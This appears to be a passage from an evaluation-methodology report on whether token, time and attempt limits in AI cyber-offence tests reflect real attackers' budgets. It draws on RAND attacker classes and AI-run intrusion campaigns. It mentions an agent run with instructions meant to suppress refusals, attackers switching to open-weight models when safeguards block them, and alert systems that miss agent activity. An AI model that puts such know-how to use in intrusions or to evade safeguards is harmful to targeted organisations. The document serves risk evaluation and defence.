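- **Rewriting the prompt.** After a failed attempt, the model revised its own instructions for the next one.
- **Further training.** They trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other tasks.
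- **Redesigning the workflow.** The model proposed new ways of organising the agent's work, and the researchers kept those that did best on practice tasks.

Rewriting the prompt was the most cost-effective method. With 8 hours on one H100 chip or the equivalent, for under $36, it raised success on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The baseline averaged 58% for single attempts of 20 turns, so the improved figure was above 81%. Part of this gain arises because the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts solves it. But prompt rewriting also beat the same number of plain repeats, so testing with a fixed number of identical attempts underestimates what an attacker could do by learning from each failure.

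Repeated attempts are less useful when the target can't be reset, as with a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues measured only single-attempt success for such targets. More turns can still help, but the effects of the agent's earlier mistakes persist.

They advise raising the number of attempts and turns until scores stop improving, and publishing evidence of the plateau. An evaluator could do this cheaply for a 2025 open-weight model on tasks written for high-school students. It is much harder when all ten models tested are still improving at 50 million tokens.

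### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on a less demanding goal, which is to find the "minimum informative budget" at which the set of tasks a model can solve stops growing. The model may still solve those tasks more reliably with more tokens, but the evaluator would know which tasks are beyond it. AISI has not yet published a full procedure.

In the 20-attempt example, the second success came at 7 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues require two successes to call a task within reach, so this task would qualify at that budget, although its success rate later rises from 10% to 35%. A budget set to test whether a task is within reach could therefore be much smaller than one set to measure the success rate.

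With only five attempts per task, however, measured reach also depends on reliability. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least two of five succeed is 26%. If a larger budget raises the chance per attempt to 35%, the chance of at least two successes rises to 57%. Reach would then appear to grow with the budget even though the model could already solve the task occasionally. More attempts would reduce this problem but cost more.

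A plateau can also be misleading. On The Last Ones, no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only full completions and doubled the budget from 5 to 10 and then 20 million tokens would have seen no completions each time and might have stopped. Counting completed steps would have shown progress earlier. Tasks that give credit for partial work are therefore better for finding the smallest informative budget than tasks with a single flag at the end.

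Evaluators also have to set the token budget again for each new model, because newer models need fewer tokens for familiar tasks but can take on longer tasks that need more. AISI reports that the latest models it tested reached higher scores with over 100 million tokens, twice the limit in the March experiment. On MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

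An evaluator could save money by running a random sample of tasks with a very large budget, finding the point beyond which the model solves few additional tasks, and using that budget for the rest of the suite. The cost per success from the same attempts would show how expensive the late solutions are. AISI is also trying to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs. The logarithmic rule is an obvious starting point, but it can't predict where a model will level off, as Sonnet 4.5 did partway through The Last Ones.

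## How the limits compare with what real attackers can spend

An amateur hacker with $1,000 could pay for about 100 attempts at the average cost of AISI's 50-million-token runs, while AISI makes five attempts per task. But in the best-documented AI-run campaign of 2026, the attacker spent about $4 on each website. The same cap can therefore be far too low for one kind of attacker and realistic for another. A test may also allow enough spending but too little time.

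### Money and number of attempts

In 2024, to help AI companies protect their models from theft, the US research organisation RAND divided attacks into five classes according to the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies these classes to the theft of research ideas.

The last four columns of the table show how many attempts each budget would buy at four prices: $2 for a CyberGym task, $10 for an average AISI run at 50 million tokens, $60 for a top-priced AISI run of the same length, and $100 for one of Irregular's most expensive challenges.

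| Class of attack | People and time | Budget | At $2 | At $10 | At $60 | At $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | 1 person, several days | $1,000 | 500 | 100 | 16 | 10 |
| 2. Professional, opportunistic | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 166 | 100 |
| 3. Crime syndicate | 10 people, several months | $1 million | 500,000 | 100,000 | 16,666 | 10,000 |
| 4. Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 5 million | 1 million | 166,666 | 100,000 |
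| 5. Top state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | 500 million | 100 million | 16.7 million | 10 million |

RAND's budgets are rough upper limits for a single operation. The lowest class also covers experienced hackers who attack at random. The third class also includes insiders, such as disgruntled employees, who have less money but already have access.

Extra attempts matter most on tasks that a model rarely solves. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, AISI's five attempts would all fail 95% of the time, while an amateur with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row, which would cost $3,000 at AISI's average price. That is affordable for one important task, but a suite of 71 would cost $213,000. A crime syndicate with 100,000 attempts could exploit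 a success rate of 1 in 100,000, which is too low for any affordable test to detect.

An attacker could also buy longer attempts. At the price AISI paid for Claude Opus on its cyber ranges, $1,000 buys about 1.2 billion tokens, or 12 times AISI's largest token budget.

All these figures are based on spending the whole budget on tokens. RAND's definitions don't specify whether the budget also has to cover salaries. If it does, the fourth class has only $100,000 per person-year of work, and most of that would go on salaries. But 1% of the class's total budget would still buy 10,000 attempts at $10 each.

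The choice of model matters more. Safeguards can stop an attacker from using the strongest models, and they blocked all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the business-logic flaws. The attacker may then have to use an open-weight model, which is usually weaker but can be far cheaper. At list prices, $1,000 buys about 840 attempts of 100 million tokens each with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but 11 with Opus. The extra attempts help less if the agent repeats its mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found on CyberGym-E2E.

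Some attackers don't pay for tokens. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes a theft from the evaluation group METR that went unnoticed for weeks. METR was not paying for the tokens and could not set a spending limit on its keys at the time. The thieves may not have used the tokens for hacking, but $600,000 is far more than the budgets of RAND's two lowest classes. It would cover 60,000 of AISI's average runs.

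Hackers also take over other people's AI servers. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using decoy servers it had left open on the internet. Two were running automated hacking tools on them, and the third was running an OpenAI Codex agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals. Attackers like these are limited more by how much access they can steal than by the price of tokens.

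### Time

An AISI attempt of 50 million tokens would take roughly 2 to 6 hours, assuming 68,000 tokens per call and the pace of the models in the original ExploitGym tests. Running 100 attempts one after another would take 9 to 24 days, longer than RAND's amateur has. Running eight at a time would cut this to between 1 and 3 days. Calendar time therefore does little to limit the number of attempts if the attacker can run several agents at once.

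Time is a bigger constraint within a single attempt. The best data on how long people take to build exploits come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report by Ablon and Bogart. They studied more than 200 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) from 2002 to 2016. Once someone had found a flaw, building a working exploit took a median of 22 days, according to Federal Times (2017). Threatpost reports that 71% of the exploits took 30 days or less and the slowest took two and a half years.

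ExploitGym tests much the same stage of the work, since its agents start with an input that triggers the flaw. Its original limit for most models was two hours, and 22 days is 264 times as long. But people sleep and take weekends off. At eight hours a day, five days a week, 22 days is about 126 working hours, or 63 times the limit.

Agents can also work faster than people. Astra needed only 41 hours for its browser exploit, although it had up to 64 subagents. RAND's data predate many of the protections in modern browsers. The comparison still gives good reason to doubt that two hours is enough for the harder flaws, but these differences mean it can't show what the right time limit is.

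The zero-day exploits in RAND's data had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, so an attacker can spread the cost of developing one over many operations. RAND argues in its 2024 report that the full cost of an attack is therefore a poor guide to what a state can afford. As an illustration, not a market price, it uses an estimate of $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for running code in Chrome. If an agency used such an exploit in 100 operations, it would cost $5,000 per operation.

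For $500,000, an attacker could instead buy about 2,450 attempts at the $204 that Mythos Preview averaged on ExploitBench. If only one produced a working exploit, it would cost the same as buying one. But the benchmark task is easier because it provides a known flaw and the patch that fixed it. A buyer of a Chrome exploit wants one that works on the current version, so the agent would first have to find a flaw. Ablon and Bogart also attribute part of an exploit's price to costs that tokens don't cover, such as test equipment and keeping the exploit working on several versions of the software.

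### What AI-run intrusions have cost

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and intervened at a few important points. By late 2026, attackers were running whole campaigns with almost no human work after the start.

Public reports give a cost for only one of the cases below. A dash means that the coverage cited here gives no figure.

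| Campaign | Scale | Time | Cost of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops, from 25 September 2026 | Over 1,200 sites attacked, over 100 companies breached | About 23 hours for a typical success | About $5,000 |
| Credential theft, reported by Google in September 2026 | Thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours | – |
| Online marketplaces, reported by Gambit Security in September 2026 | 25 companies, at least 600,000 card records | – | – |
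| The coding platform OpenCode, October 2026 | 1.4% of users affected | At least 48 hours | – |
| Automated exploitation, reported by Google in November 2026 | French media, entertainment and education sites | – | – |

The campaign against online shops was discovered because the attacker left control panels open on the web, which let Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watch the AI agents at work. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) explains how the attacker used Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates several agents. Each attack has a starting point and a goal, such as installing a program that lets the attacker control the server. The agents post what they discover to a shared board and decide what to try next, and a person can add hints.

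The attacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The agents used DeepSeek and Claude Code. In one case, they found no weakness in a company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server.

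Fagerland's estimate of $5,000 in tokens is about $50 per successful breach, or $4 per site attacked. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a similar figure, about $5 per attack project. That is close to CyberGym's $2 average, which might suggest that low dollar caps are fairly realistic for mass attacks.

Although the dollar amounts match, the token counts may differ. $4 buys about 5 million tokens at the price AISI paid for Opus and about 340 million at DeepSeek V4-Pro's list price. The actual average number of tokens depends on how the attacker divided the work between models, which is not in the reports. It could be close to AISI's smallest budget or well above its largest.

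The time limits match this attacker much less closely. A typical successful intrusion took 23 hours, while ExploitGym originally stopped most models after two. At the pace of ExploitGym's models, a single agent would make about 2,900 to 7,500 calls in 23 hours, compared with ExploitBench's cap of 300 turns. The attacker may have spent some of those hours waiting for slow scans or websites rather than calling a model. An evaluator imitating this attacker would allow a small sum of money and at least a full day.

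The campaign succeeded against roughly 8% of its targets, which was enough to breach over 100 companies because the attacker didn't need any particular one. That rate would look weak on a benchmark. But the number of victims in a mass attack is the success rate multiplied by the number of targets, so even a low score on a low-budget test can mean substantial harm.

Those breaches varied in seriousness. SharkNinja, a home appliance maker, told Reuters that the attack hit a separate site with only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The list of victims comes from Cairn's data, and most of the companies did not reply to Reuters. Taking over one web server also falls far short of taking over a whole network, which AISI's The Last Ones requires.

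The other campaigns provide more evidence about speed than cost. In the credential theft, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up agents there using a coding chatbot and written instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the agents solved technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) quotes a Google analyst who expects criminals to favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". A six-hour time limit would be realistic for a campaign like this.

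The agents that attacked OpenCode kept trying for at least two days. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that the attackers broke into some user accounts and spent the users' money, and that some users lost up to $1,700. That amount would pay for about a third of the tokens in the Cairn campaign. A successful criminal can therefore use the proceeds of one attack to pay for the next, which an evaluator cannot do.

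Google's November case is the most automated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and uses it. No person takes part in the intrusion. The claim to be first is open to dispute, since Tom's Hardware reports that an Israeli firm made a similar claim about an attack on Taiwan's government.

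That system has to finish before potential victims install the update. A test could copy this deadline by giving the agent the updated code and, say, 24 hours. A month-long test would measure something else, because by then many targets would no longer have the flaw.

Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of a 21 October update that fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP, but most did not work. The overall threat still seems to be growing. Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. These counts do not show how many of the attackers used AI.

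The public record almost certainly overrepresents careless criminals. All the malicious Cairn users appeared to want money, and Snorre suspects that state hackers know how to secure their control panels. RAND makes a similar point about the most advanced intruders, who usually go undetected for years. The $50 per breach comes from one cheap mass campaign, so it is a poor guide to what a patient attacker would spend on a single valuable target.

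A large budget also doesn't lead to damage by itself. According to Epoch AI, sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks but did not cause a catastrophe when it was released. Besides a budget, an attacker needs a reason to attack and a way to profit from it.

### People

RAND's attacker classes range from one person to 1,000 people, but most tests measure an agent that works alone. The tests are therefore most relevant to attackers with few skills, who would rely on the agent for nearly everything.

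RAND has compared people and agents on the same tasks. In its first study, novices and more technical users had eight hours to try CTF challenges with the help of AI chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

RAND's researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, or 2% of the budget that RAND assigns to an amateur. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with stuck processes.

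The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but no novices took part in the second study, so it did not test, for example, whether a beginner would notice a stuck process or know what to do about it. The second study also used newer models and let the agent run commands itself instead of advising a person, so comparing the two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

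The cost figure may also be slightly too low. In at least one case, a model used progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Using a fresh copy of the target for every attempt would have prevented this. But real attackers can benefit in the same way when an organisation has not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

An agent's value to larger groups depends on how much expert work it can replace. If a group in RAND's fourth class spent its whole budget on pay, an hour of work would cost about $50. At that rate, an expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $1,000, enough for 11 attempts with Opus at $85 each. Over those 11 attempts, a model that completed the range 10% of the time at that price would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once, rising to 98% if it completed the range 30% of the time.

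The comparison favours the agent because the range resets after every failure. It also treats people and agents as alternatives, though real attackers can combine them. Cairn lets a person post hints, and guidance helped agents solve harder tasks in Cybench. A group of experts could abandon hopeless attempts early and suggest better approaches for the rest, which is help that no token budget in a fully automatic test can replace.

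### Where tests are easier than real targets

Unlike many real networks, AISI's cyber ranges have no one watching for intruders, and most have little or no security software. The agent also faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

A higher token limit can make this difference worse, because it rewards persistence that a real defender might notice. In the notation used for the cumulative success curve, let κᵢ be the number of tokens, in millions, that attempt i used before it succeeded. Suppose each million tokens of activity carries a chance d that the defender discovers the attack and ends it. The success rate under a cap of B million tokens is then

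S_d(B) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · (1 − d)^κᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ B).

In the earlier example, seven of 20 attempts succeeded, after 4, 7, 8, 9, 17, 19 and 45 million tokens. The table shows the effect of a 5% chance of discovery per million tokens.

| Cap per attempt | Success rate with no defender | Success rate with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 20% | 14% |
| 20 million | 30% | 18% |
| 50 million | 35% | 19% |

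Raising the cap from 10 to 50 million tokens adds 15 percentage points without a defender but fewer than 5 with one. The 5% detection figure is only an illustration, and real detection would depend on what the agent does rather than how many tokens it uses. A noisy scan may take very few tokens, while hours of reading stolen files may go unnoticed. The calculation does not apply to building an exploit offline, since work on the attacker's own computer carries no risk of detection.

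*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several models to attack a staging copy of AISI's own research platform. The copy had the same defences and detection systems as the real platform but no real data. One model found a way to reach other users' data for under £150 in tokens. The attack combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

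A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. A test without defenders would have given roughly the right result for the basic system, but with the advanced one the result would depend on how quickly someone responded, which the exercise did not measure.

The agents in that exercise began with the access of an ordinary researcher. AISI's other tests also provide network access, which a real intruder would first have to obtain by deceiving an employee, buying a stolen password or exploiting an internet-facing system. A larger token budget would not make up for this missing stage, which the evaluator would have to add to the test.

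Most benchmarks also guarantee that a solution exists, whereas a real attacker may spend months on a system without finding a usable flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber is more realistic because it has no planted flaws. But in a challenge that Astra solved, the researchers had turned off the browser's sandbox, and Irregular points out that a complete attack on an ordinary browser would have needed another exploit.

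Tests also differ from real attacks in the feedback they give. A test can confirm at once that the agent has found the right flag. In Cairn, the agents themselves reported when they had reached a goal, and they may sometimes have been wrong. AISI had a related problem when it asked models to review its source code. Experienced engineers found that many of the flaws reported as serious were less severe or impossible to exploit. Sorting them made this the most labour-intensive of the three methods AISI tried, although it was the easiest to start. An attacker can skip much of that sorting by trying each suspected flaw on the target, but every failed try could alert the defender.

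Tests are also harder than reality in some ways. The attacker behind the Cairn campaign could choose from over 1,200 shops, but an agent in a benchmark can't swap the tasks it fails for easier ones. Some tests also cut off internet access, which real attackers have. A test's success rate can therefore understate the chances of a criminal looking for any weak target, though it can overstate the chances of one trying to break into a particular, well-defended company.

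### When a larger budget makes a test more realistic

For mass attacks by one person, a cap of a few dollars is close to what the Cairn campaign cost per target. A cap of 2.5 million tokens could still be much too low, because a few dollars buys over 100 times as many tokens from a cheap model. Short timeouts and small turn caps are the most misleading limits for this kind of attacker. A cap of $5 and 24 hours per target would be more realistic than one of 2.5 million tokens and two hours, and it need not cost much more on an expensive model.

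A crime syndicate that wants to build one valuable exploit can spend far more on it than any published test allows. With $1 million, several months and no defender to alert, it can make thousands of attempts, learn from the failures and keep the best result. Tests limited to five attempts at 50 million tokens, or three attempts of 300 turns, greatly understate what it could try. Evaluators can't match that spending on every task, but they could spend several thousand dollars on each of a few important targets.

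Larger token budgets are less useful for modelling state attackers. RAND's top class of attacker has $1 billion, 1,000 people and tools built up over decades. A test with 10 or even 100 times as many tokens would still leave out the state's experts and its stock of unused exploits. To learn how much AI would help such an attacker, an evaluator could give the model to a team of skilled hackers and compare their results with those of a similar team without it.

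Adding active defenders would make tests of intrusions into monitored networks more realistic than adding tokens would. Sperisen and colleagues call for such tests, but warn that they are much more complex and expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An evaluator would therefore have to report who defended the network and how quickly they could respond, as well as the agent's token limit.
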